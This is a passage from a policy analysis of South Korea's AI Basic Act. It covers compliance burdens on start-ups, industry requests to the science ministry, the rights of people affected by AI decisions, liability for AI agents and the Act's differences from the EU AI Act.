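The master plan covers copyright in more detail. Where a licensing market already exists, it calls for the government to encourage licensing. Where none exists, it would let developers use a work first and pay later, unless the owner has marked the work as off limits for AI training. This would help a developer that can't find the owners of a million old photographs, although those owners could refuse only if they knew they had the option.

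The Assembly has already amended the privacy statute separately, on 20 August 2026, to let developers use lawfully collected personal information when pseudonymous or anonymous data is inadequate and the project serves a public interest. Developers will need the privacy regulator's approval and stronger safeguards. The change takes effect six months after promulgation. Lee's bill would be broader and simpler for developers, since it mentions no case-by-case approval for non-personal data.

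### The bill on security in public bodies

Chae Hyun-il and 11 other members filed a bill on 21 July, the day the priority for AI products took effect. The bill would require public bodies to carry out a security review before using AI, control which systems the AI can reach, and prevent leaks of public data.

The two measures can work together, even though one encourages AI purchases and the other slows them down. The city office with the complaint-sorting system would consider AI products first, then check the chosen one before connecting it to residents' files. It might let the AI read complaints but not tax records. The wait for the review could be harder on a small supplier than on a large one. Chae's bill would work better if the review were lighter for AI tools that never handle confidential data.

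There is good reason for such checks, as the master plan acknowledges that hackers have broken into the government's administrative network and into companies with security certificates. Under the plan, the intelligence service is to set up a permanent facility by mid-2027 where outside experts can attack public-sector AI to find its weaknesses. The bill would go further by requiring a review for each public body. Neither Chae's bill nor Lee's appears to have passed by early December 2026.

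### ITIF's objections to the support measures

ITIF approves of state support for research, data and skills, because companies tend to spend too little on things that also benefit their competitors. But it thinks the Act takes the wrong approach to research, standards and small firms.

ITIF objects that Article 13 names ethics and safety research topics for state funding. It argues that these may not be the most urgent or promising subjects, and wants MSIT to keep a flexible research plan instead. This worry seems overstated, because Article 13 permits funding without fixing how much goes to each topic, and it covers commercialisation as well as safety. MSIT also plans to spend far more on performance and infrastructure than on safety in 2027.

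ITIF has a better case on standards. Article 14 allows the government to write technical standards itself, and ITIF fears that these would lag behind industry practice and be little used abroad. It wants companies to write them through recognised standards bodies while the government brings the parties together. That makes sense for standards such as a common data format, which is useful only if many companies adopt it.

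Leaving standards to industry makes less sense for tests that protect the public. A company that sells hiring software has an interest in an easy test for bias. ITIF seems to accept this in the same report, where it asks a state institute, the Korea Research Institute of Standards and Science, to design tests for high-impact AI. The government could leave most technical standards to industry and still write the tests it needs to enforce the law.

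The third complaint is about Article 17, which gives small and medium-sized firms priority for support. ITIF accepts that these firms create jobs and spread new technology, but says large companies do most of the investing and are better able to sell abroad. It wants support that doesn't depend on a company's size.

MSIT does not appear to have replied publicly to these criticisms, and the amended Act, as listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, still has an article on special support for small firms. Programmes outside the Act partly answer the criticisms, since LG and SK Telecom, two of the country's largest companies, were among the teams that MSIT kept in the sovereign model project in January 2026. ITIF wrote before the Act took effect, so it couldn't cite a large company that had lost support because of Article 17, and no such case seems to have been reported since.

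## What burden does the law put on startups and other companies?

The AI Basic Act gives small firms priority for state support, but they have the fewest people to carry out its duties. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what those duties cost a Korean company. The evidence consists of one survey of start-ups, the questions companies have put to MSIT, a few first-hand accounts and the requests of business groups. It suggests that most companies have more trouble finding out what the Act requires than complying with it.

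### A survey of 101 AI start-ups

Startup Alliance, an organisation that supports Korean start-ups and argues their case in policy debates, published a survey of 101 AI start-ups on 3 December 2025, seven weeks before the Act took effect. Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"* gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of companies:

| How prepared is the company? | Share | Companies |
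|---|---|---|
| It has a plan and is preparing | 2% | 2 |
| It knows about the law but hasn't done enough | 48.5% | 49 |
| It doesn't know the details and isn't prepared | 48.5% | 49 |

Of the companies in the 98 percent figure, about half hadn't learned what was in the Act, and the rest knew about it but were behind in preparing for it.

In the survey, 27.7 percent of respondents named certification of reliability and safety as the part of the Act that restricts companies most. Next came transparency about datasets (23.8 percent), the designation, registration and verification of "high-risk" AI (17.8 percent), and labels on generative AI output (15.8 percent).

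Only the last of these accurately describes a duty that many start-ups have. The Act doesn't require certification. Under Article 30, the state supports certification, and operators of high-impact AI should try to obtain it. Companies don't have to register high-impact AI either, though they can ask MSIT to confirm whether their AI is high-impact. A company has to be able to outline its training data only if its AI is high-impact. Either the respondents thought the Act was stricter than it is, or the wording of the questionnaire gave them that impression, so their answers are poor evidence of how strict the rules are.

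The companies most often cited unclear standards as the reason they found a provision burdensome. They were unsure how much they had to tell users, what counts as generative AI and how to recognise high-impact AI. They also mentioned the work of certification and of explaining their data.

Startup Alliance has an interest in showing that start-ups are struggling, and start-ups worried about the law may have been more willing to answer its survey. Even a random sample of 101 start-ups would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points on a figure near 50 percent.

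The date of the survey is also uncertain. An earlier Startup Alliance report on government AI policy used an online survey of 101 AI start-ups, conducted from 10 to 19 September 2025. Because the number of start-ups is the same, the December figures may come from that survey, although a newspaper later dated them to December. If the companies did answer in September, MSIT had presented its first draft of the decree only days earlier, which would help explain why just two had a plan.

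No later survey seems to have replaced this one in 2026. Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act* reports that the organisers of a discussion at the National Assembly on 6 January were still using the survey's figures. Newspapers repeated them after the Act took effect. But the survey came before the final decree and guidelines, so it can't show how many companies are ready now.

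### What companies ask the help desk

MSIT's free help desk had received 461 online questions by late September 2026, 조 reported:

| Subject | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Notices and labels | 212 | 46% |
| Whether AI is high-impact | 117 | 25% |
| Everything else | 132 | 29% |

The help desk has received an average of about 13 questions a week since the Act took effect. Its record is better than the survey in one respect, because the companies that contacted it had a real problem. Labels ranked fourth in the survey but first at the help desk, perhaps because companies had by then learned which duties applied to them.

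The total number of questions is a poor measure of how heavy the burden is. One company may have asked five times, while a law firm may have asked once for twenty clients. Large companies can ask their own lawyers instead, and founders who don't know about Article 31 won't ask at all. The total also excludes questions asked by telephone.

Far more companies use generative AI than sell software for hiring or lending, so one would expect more questions about labels even if both sets of rules were equally confusing. The large number of questions about labels therefore doesn't prove that those rules are the least clear. A fall in the weekly number would be just as hard to interpret, since companies might have found their answers in the guidelines or might have put the matter aside because MSIT was not issuing fines.

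### What the work consists of

A company first has to find out whether the Act covers it. It may then have to write documents, change its product and pay for legal advice.

Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?*, from January 2026, gives a first-hand account from an employee who handled policy alone at a start-up in its second major funding round. The employee had 420 pages of rules and guidelines to read and almost no time for other work, but considered the company relatively lucky because many others had nobody to do the reading. Most start-ups have no in-house lawyers, so those that took the Act seriously were visiting law firms.

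Reading 420 pages at three minutes a page takes 21 hours, or about three working days, which is manageable even for a small company. But a reader with no legal training may still not know afterward whether the company's product is high-impact.

The lawyer Lee Kwang-wook advises companies to start by listing all the AI they use, rather than by setting up an ethics committee or writing internal rules. In the column by 정 and 이, Lee suggests recording each tool's supplier, the department using it, its purpose, the data that goes in, whether customers receive the result, how much it affects decisions and who checks it. Lee's list would also include tools that staff have started using without telling anyone.

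The work needed to comply with the law depends heavily on the company. If the company behind the Seoul image app in the earlier example had ten employees, its work would be very different from that of a large platform that offers search, shopping, a chatbot and loans.

| Task | Ten-person image app | Large platform |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether the Act applies | One product, plainly generative AI; an hour or two to list its tools | Hundreds of uses across many teams, some of them in listed fields |
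| Documents | A notice to users and a short record of why the app isn't high-impact | The same for each service, plus risk plans and five years of records for any high-impact AI |
| Changes to the product | A message on the first screen, logos on downloads, perhaps metadata | Different notices for chat, voice, pictures and video; possibly a watermark in its own model |
| Legal advice | An outside firm, or the free help desk | Its own legal department, with outside firms for hard cases |

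The platform has much more to do, but the start-up may still have the heavier burden for its size. Suppose a start-up with ten employees needs two of them for two weeks to comply. That is 20 of the roughly 2,400 days its staff work in a year, or 0.8 percent. A platform with 4,000 employees would need 33 people working full-time for a year to spend the same share. These numbers are invented, but the difference is real, because a legal question takes about as much work to answer whether a service has a thousand users or ten million.

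The start-up also has to do most of its work only once. After its software is set up to add a logo automatically, labeling more pictures takes almost no extra work. A start-up that sells a hiring tool, however, has to keep monitoring risks, answering requests for explanations and updating its records for as long as it sells the tool.

### What compliance costs

The only comparable figures seem to come from Europe. *EU AI Act*, a law firm article by Whittaker, describes a survey of more than 100 AI start-ups and 15 venture capital firms, conducted while the EU's law was still a proposal. About half of the start-ups expected to spend between 160,000 and 330,000 euros to comply with the rules for high-risk AI, in line with the EU's estimate. Another 19 percent expected to spend more.

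These figures were forecasts by companies that had not yet done the work. They are probably too high for a Korean start-up with a hiring tool, because the proposed European duties went further than the Korean ones. They don't apply to the image app, which has no high-risk AI.

Judging by European cost estimates, the financial incentive to comply is weak. Even if the Korean duties cost a tenth of the lower European estimate, a start-up would spend 16,000 euros, close to the maximum Korean fine of 30 million won. The Ministry of Science and ICT could fine the start-up immediately for not telling users about the AI, but could fine it for neglecting costlier duties, such as risk management, only if it disobeyed an order. A founder who considered only money might tell users about the AI and wait for an order before doing the rest.

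The European survey also shows how hard it is to predict which companies will have duties. The European Commission had assumed that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems would be high-risk, but the start-ups' answers suggested 33 percent or more. If companies overestimate how much of the law applies to them, some will pay for safeguards it doesn't require.

Jung Joo-yeon, a policy specialist at Startup Alliance, told Asia Business Daily that start-ups increasingly treat their technology as high-impact from the first stage of development because they fear the Act could make the business fail later. Some of the burden wouldn't appear in a compliance budget, such as the loss of a useful feature that a company drops to stay out of a listed field.

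Such caution looks excessive given that, when the Act took effect in January 2026, the government said only fully self-driving vehicles ("Level 4" or above) met the high-impact threshold (Kim, *South Korea enforces world's first comprehensive AI law*, 2026). If so, hardly any start-up had the heaviest duties at that time.

That statement is hard to reconcile with MSIT's own guideline on duties, which uses a hiring system and an X-ray reader as examples. The government may have meant that a person still made the final decision wherever companies used AI in the other fields. Still, a lawyer couldn't safely tell a client to ignore Article 34 because of a remark to the press. A formal published statement, with reasons, would save small companies more money than another long guideline would.

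### The Federation's 19 requests

The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, collected its members' complaints and sent MSIT 19 requests in October 2026. These are the main ones, as 박 describes them:

| Subject | Problem, in the Federation's view | Request |
|---|---|---|
| AI for internal use | The Act doesn't make clear whether a company that builds AI for its own staff is an AI business operator | Separate it from services for customers, unless it is high-impact |
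| AI shared within a business group | Each affiliate is a separate legal person | Count sharing as internal if the group meets security and management conditions |
| AI with a new purpose | Developers and service operators both have duties on risk | Make the company that turns ordinary AI into high-impact AI responsible for the risk |
| Publication | Much of what operators of high-impact AI have to publish is core technology | Require developers to give the information to service operators instead |
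| Generative AI | The definition may include programs that calculate scores | Limit it to AI meant for making text, pictures, video and the like |
| Drug research | Companies can't tell which research tools are exempt | Name the exempt uses and set up one contact point for the health and drug safety ministries |
| Ministerial notices | The notices on high-impact and high-performance AI are still drafts | Finish them soon |

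The Federation's first proposed change concerned internal AI. Suppose a holding company builds an assistant that summarises contracts for its own staff. Purely internal use is already exempt from notices and labels, so the company would gain little from the change except certainty.

The change would matter more if the holding company shared the assistant with an insurer and a retailer in the same group. They are legally separate companies, so the holding company may be "providing" AI to them, and their staff may be users who must be notified. Telling an insurer's employees that the group's AI assistant is AI would be a formality, so the Federation's request makes sense for that case. But if the insurer then uses the assistant to write replies to policyholders, the exemption should not cover that use, even if the contract between the affiliates still describes the tool as internal.

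Other requested changes would make less difference than they appear to. MSIT's guideline already treats a company that turns a general model into a loan-screening system as the developer of that system. Putting this rule in the Act would only make it binding, though that would help the developer of the general model.

The Federation's request on publication would change more. Operators can now leave out trade secrets, so the public version may contain little detail, and a service operator that needs the full information can only ask for it. Under the Federation's plan, developers would have to give service operators their plans for managing risks, explaining results and protecting users. A ten-person company that buys AI from a large supplier would benefit more than almost any other business, because it has no bargaining power. However, a rejected job applicant could no longer look up even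 the main points on a website. MSIT could adopt the new duty and keep the publication duty as well.

Kwon Hyuk-min, who heads growth strategy at the Federation, said it wants duties that match the actual risk of the AI and the role of the company. Most of the listed requests would settle an open question. But each time the Federation asks for clarity about who has a duty, it proposes that fewer companies should have it, or that another company should.

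### Start-up groups, Naver and Kakao

On 31 December 2024, five days after the Assembly passed the Act, the research institute of the Korea Internet Corporations Association published a paper whose title called the Act a promotion law that blocks industry. The institute worried that ambiguous rules would hold the industry back, according to Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*. The association's members include Naver and Kakao, the two largest Korean internet platforms. Neither company seems to have published its own assessment of what the Act costs it.

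The start-ups' demands have broadened. In December 2025 Startup Alliance wanted specific changes before the government finished the decree: concrete criteria for high-impact AI, labelling rules that vary by medium and risk, and a computing threshold that applies to models. MSIT's guidelines partly met the second demand, since they treat text, sound and pictures differently and are stricter about deepfakes. Companies are still waiting for better high-impact criteria.

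By September 2026, Startup Alliance had listed AI rules among 12 issues for the Assembly's annual audit of the government, according to Money Today's *From AI to entrepreneurial second chances... 12 startup issues* (2026). The others ranged from working hours to help for founders whose companies have failed. The group wanted consistent AI regulation and changes to the privacy and copyright rules on training data. It also asked lawmakers to set limits on legal services that use AI according to what each service does and how risky it is.

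Its co-chairman, Lee Gi-dae, wants rules proportionate to both company size and actual risk. These can conflict, because a company of ten people can build a hiring tool that ranks a million applicants, and an unfair ranking does the same harm whoever wrote the software. Reducing the paperwork for small firms would be better than exempting them.

### How the government has responded

The government's main concession is the grace period, which protects a start-up from a fine for an honest mistake but gives no guidance on how to comply. Startup Alliance argued in December 2025 that postponed investigations and small fines would not remove enough of the legal risk. A bank choosing a software supplier, for instance, may insist on full compliance even if MSIT isn't issuing fines.

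Free advice should help small companies most, since they would otherwise have to pay a law firm. But start-ups told Asia Business Daily that they were reluctant to give the government internal documents and details of their technology. Their reluctance is understandable, because the ministry that offers the advice also enforces the Act. A company can ask a general question about logos without revealing much, but it is unlikely to get useful advice on whether a hiring tool is high-impact without explaining how the tool works.

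The guidelines contain much of what companies had asked for, but MSIT published them the day before the Act took effect, and some companies complained that this only added to the confusion. Lim Jung-wook, co-head of Startup Alliance, told reporters that founders felt some resentment: "why do we have to be the first to do this?" Ynetnews reported that President Lee responded that day by urging officials to listen to industry and give startups enough support. MSIT said it would consider a longer grace period if conditions at home or abroad justified one.

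On 16 November 2026 the government said it would revise the Act to support innovation by companies, according to a ZDNet Korea headline. The revision could make companies' duties lighter, clearer or both.

### Too strict or too unclear?

Most of the evidence supports the complaint that the rules are unclear. Start-ups in the survey mentioned unclear rules more often than any other burden, and companies use the help desk because they don't know what the rules mean. But the Center for Free Enterprise (March 2025) wrote in *AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향* that companies also welcomed legal standards because these reduced uncertainty about policy. The centre favours free markets, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate support for regulation. It also reported that companies feared a vague definition would make the high-impact category very wide.

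In late 2025, the lawyer Jaesik Moon listed three questions that the text of the Act left open for start-ups (Moon, *The Basic AI Act*): what counts as high-impact AI, how to meet the transparency and safety duties, and how much computing makes a model subject to the safety rules. The decree has since set the computing threshold, and few Korean companies have reason to worry about it now. The guidelines resolved much of the uncertainty about labels. The high-impact test still depends on judgment and remains one of the main sources of complaints.

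According to Kim, industry groups also object to the right to an explanation, calling it largely symbolic because only a handful of companies in the world can interpret how a complex AI system reaches its results. Here too, companies seem to fear a stricter rule than the one they have. Their objection would be right if the Act required a full account of what happens inside a model, but it requires only the main criteria, and only as far as technically possible. MSIT's X-ray example is a few sentences that a doctor could read aloud to a patient.

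Clearer rules would lighten the burden for some companies but not all. The image app would benefit because its duties are modest. The start-up with the hiring tool might learn that it owes every duty in Article 34. Its complaint would then be that the duties are too strict, rather than unclear, and the government would need to know what they cost and what harm they prevent. Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service wants lawmakers to make that kind of assessment before they add any rules for AI agents and robots, 김 reported. It would also be useful to assess the duties already in force.

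## Does the law protect people affected by AI?

The AI Basic Act protects people mainly by making companies manage risks, and gives affected people few rights they can enforce themselves. A rejected job applicant can report a company to MSIT, but can't use the Act to get a second decision or compensation, and probably can't use it to force an explanation. Other statutes fill some of these gaps.

### What the critics asked for

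Four organisations have led the criticism: the lawyers' association Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, the Digital Justice Network and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. In an early summary of the complaints, APC (2025), an international network of digital rights groups, criticised the lack of banned uses, the narrow high-impact category, the low penalties and the inadequate remedies for affected persons.

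On 23 January 2026, the day after the Act took effect, the four organisations accused it of turning "a blind eye to citizens' safety and human rights" in the title of a joint statement, as translated by Park. In late March, environmental, women's and digital rights groups formed a coalition called AI Civil Action, which works mostly on the Act.

The National Human Rights Commission has largely agreed with these groups, as it did over the 2023 bill. In September 2025 it urged the Assembly's speaker to be cautious about postponing companies' duties, and on 21 December it asked MSIT to strengthen the draft decree. Korean CSOs' *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*, a joint statement by 15 organisations a week later, lists the Commission's eight points. The final rules appear to have left out at least these requests:

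| The Commission's request | The rules now |
|---|---|
| Treat emotion recognition at work and in schools as high-impact AI | No such field on the list |
| Make high-impact operators protect affected persons, such as patients and applicants | A binding duty to protect users |
| Apply the safety duties from 10^25 operations | From 10^26 |
| Make operators keep records for ten years | Five years |
| Turn the duty to "make efforts to cooperate" into a duty to cooperate | Still only an effort |

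The Commission also objected that the draft decree created exceptions to MSIT's investigations without authority from the Act. A court could disregard an exception that goes beyond what the Act delegated.

Chang Yeo-kyung, who directs the Institute for Digital Rights, blames the way the government makes AI policy. In *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1. Who Does Technology Control?)* (2026), an interview by the German political foundation Heinrich Böll Stiftung, Chang says that MSIT and its agencies review assessments of basic rights internally, without consulting the Commission, and that the presidential strategy council has very few members who represent citizens or workers. MSIT has since given civil society one of the three panels in its study group on the Act, so civil society groups have a formal role in the revision, though they had much less influence on the rules now in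 force.

### Banned uses and the defence exclusion

The Act bans no use of AI, as its critics say. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of the Act's articles includes none on prohibited practices.

Whether an emotion recognition system counts as high-impact AI can depend on how it is used. Suppose a school installs cameras that estimate whether pupils are bored. The Act's entry on schools covers the assessment of pupils, so the cameras could be high-impact AI if their results counted towards a grade. If teachers only used them to watch the class, the duties for high-impact AI might not apply.

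A use of AI can still be illegal under another law, as sexual deepfakes are. The Stimson Center gives the example of xAI's model Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs of people into sexually explicit ones. The AI Basic Act would require only a label on such a picture, which does not protect the person in it. A ban in the Act could require the company to stop its model from producing these pictures, which the criminal law on deepfakes does not do.

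The complaint about defence is also accurate, though the exclusion covers only AI developed or used *solely* for defence or national security. The Commission was more worried about who decides what qualifies. The draft decree let the head of the intelligence service, the defence minister and the national police chief designate systems. The police chief could have exempted a face recognition system from the Act by calling it a security tool. The word "solely" should prevent that if detectives also use the system to find burglars, but outsiders may never learn how the police use it.

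The Commission wanted the strategy council to review decisions about whether the law applies to a military system. Secrecy is a good reason to keep the system's details from the public, but not to let the agency that uses it make that decision alone.

### Why the employer may be the protected party

The most important criticism concerns the difference between users and affected persons. In Park's example, company A develops a hiring tool, company B resells it, company C uses it to recruit, and D applies for a job at C. On MSIT's reading, A and B are operators with duties, and C is the user they must protect. D is an affected person, and A and B owe D almost nothing directly.

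In 김성이's *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026), an interview in a health equity journal, Chang says the Act's biggest problem is that it exempts the hospitals and companies that use AI on people. Chang wants patients and job applicants to have rights of their own, including the right to an explanation and the right to keep their data out of AI training.

Park generally thinks the Act regulates too much, but he agrees with the activists on this point. He compares AI rules to environmental law, which protects everyone pollution may harm, not just the factory's customers.

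The Act's text leaves more room to protect affected people than MSIT's reading does. Article 31 requires operators to notify "users", and Article 34 requires a plan to protect "users". Article 34 also requires a plan for explaining results and for human oversight of the system, without saying whom these are for. Under Article 3, affected persons should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation. A court could conclude from these provisions together that the explanation plan must serve applicants as well. It could also decide that an employer is a service operator, which Park considers the more natural reading of the definition.

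No court appears to have ruled on either question. Until one does, Article 3 sets out a principle but no procedure. It sets no deadline for answering a request, and Article 43 provides no fine for ignoring one.

### What the privacy statute adds

The Personal Information Protection Act gives people more specific rights. Its Article 37-2 applies when a fully automated system, including one that uses AI, makes a decision by processing someone's personal information. 양 describes the article as protecting consent and the right to know where AI is involved.

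The person can ask for an explanation of the decision. If it significantly affects their rights or duties, they can also refuse it. The organisation must then drop the decision or have a human reconsider it, unless it has a legitimate reason not to. Organisations must also publish the criteria and procedures they use for such decisions. Unlike the AI Basic Act, this law applies to whoever makes the decision, so it covers employers even if they don't "provide" AI to anyone.

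The right to refuse has wide exceptions. People can't refuse an automated decision if they consented to it, if a law provides for it, or if it is necessary for a contract. The whole article also excludes automated decisions by administrative authorities. People have to challenge those decisions through administrative appeals and the courts.

The biggest limit is that Article 37-2 covers only "fully automated" decisions, so a company can avoid it by having an employee take a real part in each decision. That may also take a hiring system out of the high-impact category, because MSIT's guideline covers only fully automated hiring, as Park notes. If the employee mostly follows the system's score, applicants can lose the protection of both laws without getting the human judgment that was supposed to replace it.

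### A rejected applicant looks for answers

In the earlier hiring example, the employer's recruiter reads only the 40 highest-scoring of 400 applications. One applicant ranked 212th and received a short rejection email.

The applicant may not know that AI was involved. Under MSIT's interpretation, the employer doesn't have to disclose this, and the tool's seller may have told only the employer. The applicant can look for the employer's published criteria for automated decisions. If the seller treats the tool as high-impact, the applicant can also look for the seller's summary of its risk and explanation plans, but neither source would reveal the applicant's own score.

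The applicant can write to the employer, cite Article 37-2 and ask how the system reached its result. They have a good argument that their rejection was fully automated, since nobody read their file, but the employer may reply that the recruiter approved the final list. If the employer accepts that the article applies, the applicant can also point out missing information, such as a qualification the software failed to read, and ask for a review. Refusing the decision outright will be harder if the application form included consent to automated screening.

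The applicant can report a suspected violation of the AI Basic Act to the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT). According to Shin & Kim, such reports can lead to an investigation, but the ministry doesn't have to open one, and during the grace period it generally won't. Even a successful report would lead to an order to the operator, not a new decision on the application. The applicant can also take a complaint about misuse of personal data to the privacy regulator or a mediation committee, and one about suspected discrimination to the Human Rights Commission, which can investigate but only recommend a remedy.

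A rejected loan applicant is in a stronger position because the Credit Information Act lets them ask whether the lender assessed them automatically, what the result was and which criteria mattered most. They can also submit information in their favour, have wrong data corrected and ask for a new calculation, but they still have no right to the loan.

These rights are useful only to people who suspect that AI played a part, so the lawyer Kang Ji-won's point about advance notice matters here too. A sentence on the application form disclosing the use of AI would greatly help the person in 212th place and cost the employer almost nothing.

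### Who pays for the harm?

The AI Basic Act has no article on compensation. MSIT's guideline tells operators of high-impact AI to plan how they will compensate users, but this does not give a rejected applicant a right to claim compensation.

That leaves ordinary liability law under the Civil Act, which normally requires the victim to prove that someone acted wrongfully, whether deliberately or carelessly, and that this caused a loss. The rejected applicant would struggle to prove wrongdoing because the employer and the seller hold the records, and Korea has no American-style discovery, although a court can order a party to produce particular documents. Proving that the wrongdoing caused a loss would also be hard, because the applicant would have to show that they would probably have got the job over 399 competitors.

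Two other laws can make a claim easier to win. If a company broke the privacy law, it has to prove that it was not at fault. The Product Liability Act makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, but it covers physical goods. It would apply to a robot that injures a warehouse worker, but it is doubtful that it applies to software sold on its own.

The AI Basic Act could indirectly help people harmed by AI. If an operator had no risk management plan, a court might treat this as evidence of carelessness. But the plan is mandatory only for high-impact AI and the largest models, so this won't help people harmed by other systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2023) records a bill for a separate liability law, which lapsed with the other pending bills in 2024.

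### When an AI agent causes the accident

AI agents make these problems worse because they act as well as advise. 김 reports that Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told the Seoul seminar on 16 November 2026 that an agent takes many steps in a short time, so it is hard to find out afterwards which step went wrong.

Jeong wants the law to distinguish between the roles of the model's developer and the companies that build and run the service. Suppose an AI travel agent books a flight to the wrong city. The fault may lie with the developer if the model misread the customer's request, with the company running the agent if it connected the agent to the wrong booking system, or with the airline if its website returned bad data.

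Responsibility can also shift over time. Jeong gave the example of a model that worked properly when the developer supplied it but became faulty after further training or an update. It would seem fair for the travel company to pay if it did the training, and for the developer to pay if the fault came from its automatic update.

Nobody can apply such rules without evidence, so Jeong wants companies to keep records that let investigators reconstruct an accident. The Act's five-year rule on records applies to high-impact AI, which doesn't include an ordinary AI travel agent. A useful log would show the customer's instruction, each action the agent took and the model version at the time. It would also contain a lot of private information, so lawmakers would have to decide how long companies may keep it and who may read it.

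Jeong said the Act does too little on compensation and that lawmakers should discuss how to connect it with existing damages rules and insurance. One model is Korea's system for self-driving cars, in which the owner's insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. The victim doesn't have to work out what the software did. Insurance for AI agents would be harder to price because insurers have decades of data on car accidents and almost none on agents.

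### The "AI basic society" bills

The government uses the term "AI basic society" for its goal of letting everyone share in the benefits of AI. It is one of the twelve fields in the 2026–2028 master plan. Lawmakers filed two very different proposals under this name in the summer of 2026.

The first came on 14 August from Lee Hae-min of the Rebuilding Korea Party, together with Lee Ju-hee of the Democratic Party. It deals with people who lose work because of AI, and consists of one new law and two amendments to finance statutes. According to ZDNet Korea's *AI 전환 충격 선제 대응한다* (2026), the package would:

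- give people a right to retraining, help with finding new work and a minimum standard of living
- make companies plan for retraining, and notify and consult staff before large changes in employment
- charge a levy on businesses whose use of AI or automation replaces a significant amount of work, and put the money into a support fund
- reduce or waive the levy for companies that keep or create jobs, or that can't afford it.

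These measures would address a harm that the AI Basic Act hardly touches, though they wouldn't help the applicant in 212th place challenge the ranking. The levy would be the hardest to run. If a call centre buys a chatbot and cuts 50 jobs in a year when it also loses a major client, officials would have to decide how many of those jobs the chatbot replaced. A company could also avoid the question by not replacing staff who leave.

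Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and other members filed the second proposal on 2 September. It concerns decisions about individuals, mainly in public services. ZDNet Korea's *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의* (2026) reports that people would have the right to use basic AI services, have an AI decision explained, object to it and have it reviewed, and seek a remedy. A new subcommittee would investigate violations and could order corrections.

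This would fill a gap, because Article 37-2 of the privacy law excludes automated administrative decisions. If a welfare system wrongly marked someone as ineligible, they could ask for the reasons and a review without first going to court. They could also complain to a body whose main job is to protect their rights, whereas MSIT must also promote the industry.

The bill's reach into the private sector is less clear. It names finance and labour among its fields, but its sponsors present it as a special law on public services and people's rights, so it might well not cover private employers. The bill would also create another presidential committee, a national plan every three years and regional centres. That fits badly with the strategy council's November decision to amend existing laws before writing new ones. Lawmakers could avoid the conflict by moving the rights to explanation and review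 into the AI Basic Act and leaving out most of the new bodies. Neither proposal appears to have passed by early December 2026.

### Ethics principles without sanctions

On 24 August 2026 the government announced national AI ethics principles, which Article 27 of the Act provides for. The seven principles are based on three values: human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity. They cover human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. The government describes them as shared standards for everyone who develops or uses AI.

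Korea's AI ethics principles include much of what the critics want. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* that the transparency principle calls for information about AI use, its limits and its criteria, particularly when it affects someone's rights or opportunities. The principle therefore covers the job applicant, and under it both the employer and the seller should be open.

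However, nobody has to follow the principles. Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, told Lee that "there are no sanctions for not following them". Choi regards them as a declaration of values and wants industries to write more concrete codes. An industry official said that companies developing AI have to do these things anyway, so the principles would have little practical effect.

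The official's remark may be true of careful companies, but they were never the main concern. The principles could have more effect if the government turns them into the case studies and checklists it has promised for each sector. A public body buying hiring software could then require the supplier, by contract, to complete the checklist, which would make the principles' recommendations binding on that supplier.

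### The government's case for lighter rules

MSIT defends the Act as "minimum necessary regulation". According to Park, the ministry saw almost no high-impact AI in use when the Act took effect, so it described the rules for high-impact AI as aimed mainly at future risks.

There were also practical reasons to treat employers and hospitals as users. If every organisation that applied AI to people were an operator, the Act would regulate a large part of the economy, including many small businesses that don't understand the software they buy. MSIT also wanted to avoid duplicating other laws. The decree exempts digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the high-impact duties if they meet their own sector's rules.

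The duplication argument is convincing for medical devices, which regulators already test before doctors can use them, but weak for hiring, where no equivalent sector law requires employers to tell applicants why software rejected them. The concern about small businesses is a good reason to exempt them from risk management plans, but telling applicants about the use of AI and having a person answer their questions would be much cheaper.

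The government has partly accepted the criticism. In January 2026, 17 organisations complained that the draft master plan neglected risks and individual rights, as MLex's *South Korea civil society submits comments on AI action plan* (2026) reported. Under Item 34 of the final plan, MSIT is to amend the Act so that it protects "affected persons" instead of "users", and to divide duties more clearly among developers, distributors and the organisations that use AI.

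Changing the word would still leave open who must protect affected people. Park proposes making organisations that use AI responsible for disclosure and impact assessments, starting with assessments in the public sector. A separate law, already passed, will require public bodies to assess the impact of their AI from 28 February 2027. Park would leave most other duties during use, such as real-time human oversight, to the laws of each sector. That would protect job applicants only if lawmakers also added rules on AI to employment law.

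## How does it differ from the EU AI Act, and was it the first law of its kind?

The EU AI Act applies directly in all 27 member states. The EU adopted it in June 2024, six months before South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. The European duties start in phases between February 2025 and August 2028, whereas the Korean ones all started on 22 January 2026. Each law has duties in force today that the other lacks, and which law was first depends on whether one counts adoption or full effect.

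### What the EU postponed

Many comparisons of the two laws are out of date because the EU amended its Act in July 2026. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July and mainly postponed the duties for high-risk AI, which would have started on 2 August. It explains that the technical standards and the national systems for checking AI products were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

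The duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and lending, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI used as a safety part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, start on 2 August 2028. 정 reported that the transparency duties began on 2 August 2026 as planned.

An independent online guide to the amendment, *Digital Omnibus on AI: what changed in the EU AI Act*, warns against calling it simply a delay. The amendment also added two bans and a deadline for marking AI-generated content, all of which took effect on 2 December 2026. It softened an existing duty to make sure that staff understand AI, so the guide's claim that the EU rolled back nothing already in force is slightly overstated.

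### The two laws side by side

The European column follows *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended law.

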